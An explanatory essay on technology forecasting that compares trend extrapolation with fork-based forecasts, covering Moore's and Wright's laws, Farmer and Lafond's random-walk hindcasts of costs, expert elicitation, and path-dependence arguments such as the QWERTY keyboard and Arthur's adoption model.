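# Trend Lines and Forks in Forecasts of Technological Progress

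## What a trend forecast and a fork forecast each say

Technology forecasting estimates how well a technology will perform, or how much it will cost, at some later date. Forecasters usually start from a quantity with a history, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the price of a solar panel, or the length of task that an AI system can complete. They can then extrapolate the trend, assuming that the quantity will keep changing at its past rate, or they can look for forks. A fork is a point where a technology's future divides into distinct courses, and a forecaster could give each course a probability. For example, an invention may or may not arrive, or an industry may adopt one design and drop its rival.

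Trend forecasts and fork forecasts overlap more than their advocates sometimes admit, because a forecaster who expects a fork still has to project a trend along each branch.

### Straight lines and doubling times

Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. On an ordinary chart, such growth looks nearly flat for years and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to judge by eye whether the rate is steady. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, for example from 1 to 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage then appears as a straight line.

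The algebra is short. If a quantity starts at y₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is

y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T)

and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T, the number of doublings per year. "The doubling time is constant" and "the line is straight on a logarithmic scale" are thus one claim in two wordings. A doubling time of two years means growth of about 41% a year. Ten years hold five such doublings, and five doublings make a 32-fold increase.

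Small differences in slope matter a great deal over a decade. The best-known trend of this sort is Moore's law, which describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* (Dosi and Nelson, 2009) gives its doubling time as two to three years. Over ten years, the number of transistors would grow about 10-fold if it doubled every three years and 32-fold if it doubled every two.

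A trend forecast includes a choice of scale. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with confirmed Covid cases in the United Kingdom in February 2020. A straight line through the raw counts from late February predicted a slow rise, an extra 0.002 cases per million each day. A straight line through the logarithms of the same counts predicted exponential growth, which was much closer to what had happened by mid-March. But exponential growth could not continue indefinitely. Worldwide cases were doubling perhaps every four and a half days early that year, and at that pace everyone on Earth would have caught the virus within four months.

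Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first, then slows and levels off. The limit is easy to see in the notes' example of Tesla, whose revenue grew by around 50% a year from 2015 to 2020. At that rate, its revenue would make up more than half of the American economy by 2035. But we can know that a trend must end without knowing when, and according to the notes, most people underestimate how long trends last.

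### Three kinds of fork

Forks differ in what they do to the line.

A **jump in level** occurs when one advance multiplies the measure at a stroke and progress then resumes at the old pace. On a logarithmic chart the line breaks off and restarts higher up, parallel to its earlier course. Suppose that a measure which doubles every two years jumps eightfold. It has gained three doublings, or six years of ordinary progress, and it stays eight times above the old line from then on. (Researchers who count such discontinuities measure them in just this way, in years of progress at the earlier rate.)

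In a **change of slope**, the doubling time shortens or lengthens, and the measure gradually moves away from its old trend line, with no jump at the start. If the doubling time falls from two years to one, the measure is only 19% above the old line after six months, a difference that ordinary scatter in the data could hide. After ten years, it is 32 times as high as the old line.

In a **switch of design**, engineers replace one device with another, factories close, and specialists retrain, but performance keeps improving along the same trend line.

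The table follows a measure that starts at 1 and doubles every two years, and supposes that each fork opens at the very start.

| Years elapsed | No fork, or a switch of design | Eightfold jump in level | Doubling time falls to one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 32 | 256 | 1,024 |

The jump matters more than the change of slope for the first six years. After that, the change of slope matters more, and the difference keeps growing. So a forecaster looking two years ahead and one looking ten years ahead could reasonably worry about different forks in the same technology.

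So an argument about one kind of fork often fails for another. Evidence that industries have repeatedly replaced one design with another does not yet show that a doubling time will change. The absence of jumps in a long record does not rule out changes of slope. And a smooth performance curve does not prove that the winning design was bound to win, since a rival might have followed the same curve or a steeper one.

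Park and Magee (2016) make this separation explicit in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*. They used citations between patents to look for breaks in knowledge, and tested their measures on magnetic data storage, where engineers agree that the giant magneto-resistance spin valve, a sensor, was a breakthrough. The best measure ranked the patents behind that sensor near the top. But they don't infer a break in performance from a break in knowledge. They argue that performance in every field improves exponentially over the long run, and that no known result demonstrates a statistically reliable jump, contrary to earlier claims that "game changers" can improve performance five- to tenfold or cut costs by 30–50%. They also point out that when a field improves fast, a few missing data points can make steady progress look like a leap.

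Missing data is an objection to either conclusion, because a sparse record can hide a real jump as easily as it can create a false one. Their finding is also narrower than it sounds, because they define a field as a set of artifacts that perform one function *by means of one recognisable body of knowledge*. Under this definition, a new field begins when a new body of knowledge takes over the function, so neither field's chart shows the break between the old technology and the new.

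In *French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (1994), a study of long-distance signalling before the electric telegraph, the economic historian Alexander Field argues that technology's steady contribution to overall economic growth masks histories that are often highly discontinuous in single sectors. The way a good or service is produced may stay much the same for decades, even centuries, until a breakthrough replaces it with little warning. The same event can therefore be an abrupt fork for one sector and not show up in the national accounts, so any claim that a technology "forked" has to specify the measure used.

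### Paradigms and trajectories

Much of the vocabulary of forks comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science. In the narrow sense that Kuhn came to stress, a paradigm is a piece of research that a scientific community takes as its model, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions or Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. In the wider sense, it is everything the community shares, including theories, instruments, values, and a view of which problems are worth solving. Most of the time scientists do what Kuhn called normal science: they solve familiar types of puzzles by familiar methods, and the solutions accumulate. They mostly ignore or explain away the anomalies, the puzzles they can't solve. If enough troublesome anomalies accumulate, the community loses confidence in its paradigm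 and may replace it with a rival, a change known as a paradigm shift.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains that scientific revolutions differ in quality from normal science and are "not merely periods of accelerated progress", though people often use the phrase to mean sudden rapid progress. A revolution revises beliefs and practices, and it can even leave scientists without an explanation for something they had once explained, though Kuhn thought that their power to solve puzzles grew overall. He also thought that no rules compel scientists to abandon a paradigm at a given moment or to choose a given successor. Such a revolution is hard to forecast because it has no fixed date or direction and may change which quantity is worth plotting.

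The economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea to industry in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He brought the term "technological paradigm" into the economics of innovation, though he was not the first to use it, as Peine (2006) notes in *Technological Paradigms Revisited*. In Peine's account of the definition, a technological paradigm is a model for solving selected technical problems, based on selected scientific principles and selected materials. The internal combustion engine and the semiconductor are both examples. Within each paradigm, engineers know roughly what to improve and how, and their efforts follow a trajectory, a path of steady improvement in a few characteristics that users care about. Aircraft followed two trajectories, one civilian and one military, with regular gains in the trade-offs among power, take-off weight, speed and range.

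Dosi and Nelson call progress along a trajectory "normal" however large or fast it is, so even a thousandfold gain in transistors per chip can be normal progress. They keep "radical" for innovations that come with a change of paradigm, which can include a new kind of device that at first performs no better than the old one.

Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, expect regular patterns of improvement to break mainly when the underlying knowledge changes radically, and Dosi and Nelson hold that a new paradigm generally brings new trajectories. Much of the apparent conflict with Park and Magee comes from the fact that a trajectory, for Dosi, is a direction through several characteristics at once, whereas a trend forecaster usually plots one. When solid-state components replaced the thermionic valve (the glass vacuum tube of early radios and computers), the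 trajectory changed because engineers became less concerned with heat loss and much more concerned with miniaturisation. Yet Dosi and Nelson also present microelectronics as a single long-term pattern of improvement that runs through successive families of devices. The term "paradigm shift" can therefore refer to a switch of design, a change of slope or both.

Recent attempts to measure paradigm shifts do not fill that gap. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues, 2026) scores patents on their impact on later work, their novelty, and their tendency to make earlier inventions obsolete. It calibrates the score on inventions honoured by the American National Inventors Hall of Fame and finds that a patent's weakest property determines its score, so great impact cannot make up for middling novelty. Few patents can score highly, because they must do well on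 all three properties. But none of these properties is a rate of improvement, so a forecaster could not use a list of the highest-scoring patents to find where a trend had bent.

Some shifts have no clear date either. Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*, concede that clean revolutions do not always occur, and that ordinary advances sometimes intertwine with new sources of knowledge, as when electronics-based factory automation converges with AI. A forecaster who describes such a history as a fork is simplifying it, though the simplification may still be useful.

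### Two forecasts of one measure

A simplified example shows how the two kinds of forecast differ. A measure doubles every two years, so it will grow 32-fold in ten years. But there is a 20% chance that its doubling time immediately drops to one year, in which case it would grow 1,024-fold.

A forecaster who extrapolates the trend predicts that in ten years the measure will be about 32 times what it is today. A careful one adds a margin for the scatter of past data around the trend line. A forecaster who models the fork gives a four-in-five chance of 32-fold growth over the same period and a one-in-five chance of 1,024-fold growth. Both consider 32-fold growth the most likely result, but they disagree about the remaining one-in-five chance and whether leaving it out of a forecast matters.

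The example is artificial. Its fork opens immediately or never, whereas a real one might open in any year, so a forecaster would need a hazard rate, the probability that the fork opens in a given year if it has not opened already. The doubling time in the example can shorten but not lengthen. Most importantly, the 20% is given, whereas a real forecaster would have to defend it.

There are three main positions on such cases. Advocates of extrapolation hold that the past rate of change is the best available guide, because the record already includes the breakthroughs and setbacks of its period. Historians who stress contingency reply that technologies were shaped by events that could easily have gone differently. In their view, the results look inevitable only in hindsight, because of path dependence (the lasting effect of the order of early events) and lock-in (the difficulty of leaving an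 established technology). Those who model forks want to keep the trend line and add branches, each with its own probability, in what statisticians call a mixture.

They part on four questions:

- How often have technology trends broken abruptly?
- What do data on computing power add to a trend in AI?
- Do separate breakthroughs, each hard to foresee, add up to one smooth curve?
- Can anyone estimate the probability of a fork beforehand, and test the estimate? Dosi and Nelson give a reason for doubt: a known trajectory narrows engineers' uncertainty about what is coming, they argue, without turning it into a risk with calculable odds.

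## The case for extrapolating trends

Advocates of extrapolation claim that the past rate of change is the best guide to the future, and that anyone can measure how far to trust a projection by making the same kind of projection for past years and checking the errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015) work out both claims in detail in *How predictable is technological progress?*

Farmer and Lafond start with three energy technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has stayed within a factor of about three over 150 years and shows no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive since its early days. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and by 2013 it cost $0.82, about 2,330 times less. The next 20 years may not look like the past, so they test extrapolation with hindcasts. They forecast using only the data available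 at some earlier date, then compare the result with what followed.

### A random walk with a slope

In its simplest form, the trend forecast for a cost p in year t is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt)

where p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10% a year. Real costs scatter around any such line, so the forecaster has to assume something about the scatter.

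The traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost, y, by regression:

y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is a random error that is independent from year to year. If a shortage pushes solar panel prices 30% above the trend line this year, the regression still forecasts that next year's price will be on the line. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) gives an example. Solar costs had risen in the last years of its data, so the fitted line implied a sharp drop in the first year of the forecast.

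Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

In this model, each year's cost starts from last year's cost and changes by the drift and a random shock, so shocks accumulate. If panels become 30% more expensive than expected, the forecast line shifts up by 30% and continues at the old slope. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecasts better on average than the regression, especially over short horizons.

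### How the error grows

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. The intermediate years cancel out of that average, so it depends only on the first and last costs in the window. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the latest cost. The error has two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

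Suppose that the shocks are independent and that each has variance K². The sum of τ shocks then has variance τK². An average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the error in the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift perfectly. The second comes from the shortness of the record, and it overtakes the first once the forecaster looks further ahead than the record reaches back. K is itself an estimate, so Farmer and Lafond divide the error by the estimated K and add a correction:

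expected squared error, in units of estimated K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The correction doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 and hardly matters when m is 33. The table omits the correction and gives the typical error size as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

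Shocks in real cost data are not quite independent, because a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the following year. The expected squared error then becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

which reduces to the simpler formula when θ is zero.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

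Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost records, ranging from transistors and solar panels to beer and sorbitol, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. They estimated each drift from five yearly changes, because short windows leave more years to forecast. They made forecasts from every possible starting year for every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

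The squared errors grew roughly as τ + τ²/m, where τ is the forecast horizon in years and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. After Farmer and Lafond divided each error by its predicted size, the errors of very different technologies at very different horizons followed the same bell-shaped distribution. When they used longer windows of past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicted. This is some evidence against frequent forks, because if drifts changed often, old data would mislead the forecaster, and longer windows would reduce the errors less than predicted or even increase them.

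The model matches the width of the error distribution less impressively than its shape. With θ at zero, it predicts squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, so Farmer and Lafond chose the value that best matched the errors, 0.63. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging the results gave about 0.25, which was too low to fit. They say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified. The hindcasts therefore test how errors grow, but the overall size of the predicted errors comes partly from tuning. There is also some evidence of bias at horizons beyond 11 years, where real progress was slightly slower than forecast.

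### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels runs from 2013 to 2030. It uses 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10, a K of 0.15 and a θ of 0.63.

1. The expected change in the logarithm of the price is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7. Since e^−1.7 is about 0.18, the median forecast for 2030 is 18% of $0.82, or 15 cents a watt in 2013 dollars.
2. The simple formula gives τ + τ²/m = 17 + 289/33, or about 25.8. Allowing for θ raises this to about 47.4.
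3. The square root of 47.4 is about 6.9. Multiplied by K, it gives a standard deviation of about 1.03.
4. A 95% interval therefore runs from about 2 cents to about $1.13 a watt.

The price in 2030 would match or exceed the 2013 price only if the errors added up to at least 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations. The probability of that is about 5%, as Farmer and Lafond report. If they had treated the shocks as independent, the same calculation would have given little more than 1%, so the tuning of θ matters most for unlikely outcomes.

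The same method can compare two technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagine a rival that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and, like coal, has no downward trend. The probability that solar is cheaper passes one half after about 11 years, in 2024.

Evidence since then suggests that solar has progressed at least as fast as the median forecast. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) re-estimated the drift from a longer record and got −0.12. At that rate the price would fall by 87% in 17 years instead of 82%, though part of the difference may come from how far back the longer record goes. Quartz, a business news site, reported that solar prices crept up in early 2021 because polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, had become much more expensive. But *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 data paper, still warns that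 many published projections are too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries. The forecast can't be properly tested until 2030, and even then a single price will be weak evidence for or against such a wide distribution.

Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar *output* has done much worse. At the time, solar supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy and had grown by 42.5% a year since 1983, while total consumption grew by 2.6%. If both rates had continued, solar would have reached 20% by 2027, but it is nowhere near that share. They gave no error estimate for this projection and warned that production seems more likely than cost to stray from an exponential trend. They noted that extrapolating nuclear output in 1980 would have produced a far too optimistic forecast.

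### Wright's law and Moore's law

The method so far is a generalised Moore's law, in which cost depends only on the date. Its main rival among forecasting rules is Wright's law, which the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplane production. As Our World in Data, a statistics website, explains, it ties progress to experience: each doubling of the total number of units ever made lowers the cost by the same percentage. In logarithms,

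log cost = constant + ω × log cumulative production

Lafond and colleagues estimate ω for solar panels at −0.38. Since 2^−0.38 is about 0.77, each doubling of cumulative production has cut the price by about 23%.

Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts with six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. An argument the economist Devendra Sahal made in 1979 explains the near-tie. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r while cost changes at a steady rate μ, Wright's law holds automatically, with ω = μ/r. For solar panels, μ = −0.121 and r = 0.318, so ω = −0.38, as Lafond and colleagues found.

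In Lafond and colleagues' own hindcasts of 51 technologies, the two laws mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true future production, which no real forecaster would have. For a business-as-usual forecast, then, extrapolating from time works almost as well as extrapolating from planned production.

The laws give different forecasts when the pace of production changes, for example because a government starts buying panels in bulk. Under Moore's law the purchases don't affect the cost, while under Wright's law they make it fall sooner, if production causes the fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this causal link, because cheaper goods also sell more. RethinkX, a think tank, describes a study of a case in which falling costs were not driving production and cumulative production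 did not grow exponentially. Growing production explained about half of the fall in cost, and unspecified factors that changed with time explained the rest. If that split holds more widely, forecasters can partly predict the effect of a fork such as a surge in production.

Forecasters who use Wright's law must also choose whose experience to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water. Designers of different electrolysers, or makers in different regions, may learn from one another or only from themselves. The study finds that defensible assumptions about this produce materially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate. Forecasters who report only the uncertainty in the rate therefore understate their uncertainty.

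### What becomes of the forks

Farmer and Lafond agree that trends sometimes break, and they point to several clear breaks in their own data. They don't model these breaks, but their hindcasts cover the periods when they happened. The measured errors therefore include the effect of the breaks, and the value of θ fitted to those errors widens every later forecast. The solar forecast also allows for breaks more directly, because solar prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of K and widened the interval for 2030. On this view, a forecaster who uses the full distribution has already allowed for breaks of the usual size and frequency, without having to predict any of them.

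The random walk model treats a fork that shifts the level as a large shock, but a fork that changes the slope is harder to handle because the model assumes constant drift. Frequent changes in drift could make squared errors grow faster than τ², and Farmer and Lafond saw no sign of that in the pooled data. This counts against frequent changes of slope, but a few technologies could still have changed course without much effect on an average over thousands of forecasts.

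*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that space launch costs follow Wright's law almost perfectly, but a statistical test suggests a break in the trend around 2010, when costs began to fall faster with experience. The study's central forecast therefore assumes that the amount of payload sent to orbit will keep growing at its average rate since 2010, 13.3% a year. The cost per kilogram would then fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 by 2040. The study also tries windows of 10 and 30 years, because the choice of starting date is partly arbitrary. Testing for a past break helps with that choice, but nobody could have run this test in 2009 because it needs data from after the break.

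Pooling past errors discards whatever the forecaster knows about a particular fork. If a cost may start to fall twice as fast, a mixture forecast puts the extra probability on lower costs. Farmer and Lafond's distribution would spread it evenly above and below the trend line, as if a slowdown were equally likely. An even spread is sensible for a forecaster who knows nothing about the fork, but it wastes any good evidence the forecaster has.

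### Trend lines against experts

The usual alternative to extrapolation is to ask specialists. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask them for a best guess and a range of possible costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such answers with forecasts from versions of Moore's law and Wright's law. They tested forecasts from various earlier dates for six energy technologies against costs in 2019.

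In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models predicted costs better than the experts did. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges. Width may explain part of the difference, since wider ranges are more likely to contain the real cost and the experts' ranges were generally narrower in a second set of forecasts, for 2030. It can't explain all of it, because the models' medians were also closer to the real cost for five of the six technologies. The paper cautions that it could compare only a few technologies over at most ten years, and that the result doesn't show models to be better in most cases.

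For almost every technology, costs also fell faster than both methods' median forecasts. Meng and colleagues suspect that policy, social and market forces caused a structural change across the energy sector. The pattern counts against the trend forecasters' answer to forks, since their errors should have fallen on both sides of the line. But it is weaker evidence than five or six separate failures would be, because one change in policy can speed up several energy technologies at once.

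Most experts did not expect the cost of onshore wind power to fall as fast as it did. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that it fell by 35–46% per doubling of capacity over five years, two to four times the long-term rate. Extending the old trend would have missed this drop too. Surveys by Beiter, Wiser and colleagues, in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*, show that experts' forecasts of 2050 costs halved between 2015 and 2020.

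Experts have reasons to be cautious about steep trends. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that they risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that much in a decade. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Vested interests and colleagues' opinions can bias a forecast in either direction.

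The most famous misses concern solar deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog post, reproduces a chart comparing successive projections from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* with the actual figures. The agency projected year after year that new installations would level off, but they kept growing. Way and colleagues (2022) report that most energy-economy models have underestimated the deployment of renewables and overestimated their costs. The agency's projections are strictly scenarios that depend on assumptions about policy, but planners use them as forecasts, and they were too low for years. Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation to 2027 was too high, so trend forecasters look less successful on deployment than on cost.

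A similar argument has started over AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) blames such misjudgements on "exponential blindness", a failure to grasp how quickly steady percentage growth adds up. The institute's finding is evidence against the experts' caution, but it doesn't compare their forecasts with an extrapolated trend. Also, unlike unit costs, benchmark scores have a maximum.

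### Survivors, and breaks outside the sample

A technology enters these datasets only if somebody kept making it and recording its cost. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, measured in consistent units. Designs that engineers abandoned early rarely leave such a record. The hindcasts therefore measure how costs change while a technology remains in production, and they can't show how often an industry gives up on one.

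Farmer and Lafond also selected technologies using information from the future. They dropped 13 of their 66 records because the improvement was not statistically significant over the whole period, which a forecaster halfway through could not have known. Most of the 13 were commodities such as crude oil and corn, or other products that had hardly improved, but a technology that improved quickly for ten years and then stalled could also fail the test. Farmer and Lafond's results held when they discarded half of the remaining technologies at random, so no small group drives the results, but this check doesn't show how including the 13 dropped records would have changed them.

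Of the remaining 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals. Most of the chemical records stop abruptly because they come from a book published in 1972, a year before the oil crisis made many of those chemicals more expensive to produce, so the hindcasts never tested the trends against it. Long records also yield far more forecasts than short ones. American milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, though Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight does not qualitatively change the results. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the data probably have "a strong sample bias", which limits how far the results apply to other technologies.

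Better sampling would not solve the problem of very rare breaks. The 53 records add up to about 1,000 years of observation. If each technology had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of some kind of huge break, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a sample of that size contained none. At three in 1,000, the chance of seeing none would still be about 5%, and a given technology would have about a 6% chance of such a break within 20 years. Farmer and Lafond looked for signs that extreme shocks were more common than their model assumes and found little, but they searched the same 53 records, which provide little evidence about events absent from them. The solar forecast's 5% chance of no price fall by 2030 thus depends on the assumption that solar's future shocks resemble those in the sample.

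Farmer, Lafond and Way have replied mainly by improving the tests and applying the method more widely. Lafond and colleagues worked out the expected errors for Wright's law as well, and found the actual errors compatible with them. Way and colleagues applied probabilistic cost forecasts, which they describe as validated on more than 50 technologies, to the whole energy system, and concluded that reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 would probably bring economic gains. The comparison with 2019 costs, which Way co-authored, tested the models against experts who had made their forecasts without knowing the outcome. None of this work makes up for the lack of data on abandoned technologies, but it does show that the method is useful beyond its first dataset.

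Farmer and Lafond also make a more limited claim, which these objections do not refute. They present their random-walk model as a benchmark and expect forecasters to beat it by adding data on production, research spending or patents. No rival has yet done so convincingly. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and noted that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best. Anyone who claims to foresee a fork can try to show that their method makes smaller errors than the random walk on the same past data.

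New technologies have no record to extrapolate, so some researchers now combine trends with expert judgement. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes one such method, which Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts, who understood the technology well, how complex its design is and how much each installation must be adapted to its site. They then used the answers to pick a range of learning rates from the historical records of older technologies with similar traits. When they tested the method on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs.

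## The historians' case that technology takes contingent paths

Forecasters' hindcasts use cost records from technologies that people kept making. Historians also study abandoned designs, and many conclude that chance did much to determine which designs succeeded.

A historian who argues this way goes back to a particular date and reconstructs the options that people had at the time, including those that later disappeared. The historian then asks what small change, such as a different first customer, would have altered the outcome. If a small change would have been enough, a trend line through the surviving designs looks more inevitable than it was, because nobody could have known beforehand which designs belonged on it. (The method has a weakness of its own, since an imagined alternative seems more likely the more detail the historian adds.)

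### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example, from the economic historian Paul David, is the order of the letters on a keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome.

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, was by David's count the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. He and two friends applied for a patent in 1867. Their machine's typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the result. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and the machine then printed the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys, originally in alphabetical order, to make jams rarer. In 1873 the arms makers E. Remington and Sons took over production,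 and their mechanics finished the layout. One of their changes moved the R to the top row so that a salesman could impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER from a single row.

Few people bought the machine at first. It cost $125, the economy was depressed, and by 1878 the venture was close to bankruptcy. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival inventors had by then found ways to avoid the jamming. Lucien Crandall put the type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and Blickensderfer typewriters also did without typebars, and they came with an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row, DHIATENSOR, had the letters to spell over 70% of English words. The engineering reason for QWERTY was disappearing, yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY, by then known as "the Universal", as an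 option.

David's explanation is that typists had learned QWERTY. Touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices needed typists who could use their machines, and trainees wanted to learn the layout that most offices had. As more QWERTY machines were sold, more people had reason to learn the layout, and the growing supply of trained typists gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines.

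He names three factors. The machine and the typist's skill had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. The whole system became cheaper to use as more people joined it. And typists couldn't easily unlearn a layout, so their investment in learning it was nearly irreversible. But manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, and even more cheaply with the newer designs, so they adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was in lock-in, meaning that leaving the established technology would cost more than any single user would gain.

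### Arthur's model of two technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled such contests mathematically in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The model became widely known through an article he published in 1989.

Technologies A and B compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each makes a single, permanent choice. Half of them are R-types, who naturally prefer A, and half are S-types, who naturally prefer B. The payoff also depends on how many people have already chosen each technology, n_A and n_B:

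| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

If r and s are positive, a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. An R-type then gives up A and chooses B as soon as

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r

and an S-type gives up B and chooses A as soon as

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

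In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Douglas Puffert gives an example with numbers adapted from Arthur. Each type of adopter initially gets a payoff of 10 from its preferred technology and 8 from the other, and each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of it. Once either technology leads by more than 2/0.1 = 20 adoptions, everybody chooses it, and its lead can only grow.

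Until then, A's lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, depending on which type of adopter happens to come next. This is a random walk, and standard results give its behaviour. If lock-in occurs at a lead of 21, it takes 21² = 441 adoptions on average. If A currently leads by k, the probability that A eventually wins is

(21 + k)/42

Technology A starts with a 50% chance of winning. If the first adopter is an R-type, A's chances rise to 52%, and a lead of ten adopters raises them to 74%. Each adopter before lock-in changes A's chances by the same 2.4 percentage points, and later adopters don't change them at all. A historian who looks for the single accident that made A win may therefore be choosing one of several hundred adoptions that had equally large effects.

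With diminishing returns, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, so adopters turn to its rival. Arthur shows that small events, such as the order in which adopters arrive, then average out. An observer who knows everyone's preferences and payoffs can therefore predict where the market shares will settle, which isn't possible with increasing returns. After lock-in, a subsidy no longer works unless it closes the whole gap in payoffs.

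Arthur defines "small events" as those outside the observer's knowledge, so his argument doesn't require the world to be random. The observer in his model lacks only the order in which people arrive, but still can't forecast the outcome.

### An urn with two balls

David compares the keyboard market to a Pólya urn, which shows the same difficulty with almost no economic assumptions. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each draw stands for one adoption.

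The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. This pattern continues. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n!/(k! × (n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of k. After 100 draws, every number of reds from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

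So a forecaster knows that the urn will hold exactly 102 balls after 100 draws, but has no idea what share will be red. The chance that between 40 and 60 of the draws will be red is only 21%, compared with about 96% for getting that many heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin.

The share in any one urn settles early. If the first draw is red, the chance that red holds the majority in the long run rises from 50% to 75%. If eight of the first ten draws are red, it is about 97%. Historians and political scientists use the term "critical juncture" for a short period like this, when choices are open and have lasting effects. Someone who started recording after the first hundred draws would see a nearly constant share and might suppose some underlying cause kept it there.

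The simple urn usually ends with both colours well represented. David appeals to a generalised version in which the leading colour has a greater advantage, so that one colour's share approaches 100%, though nobody can predict which colour it will be.

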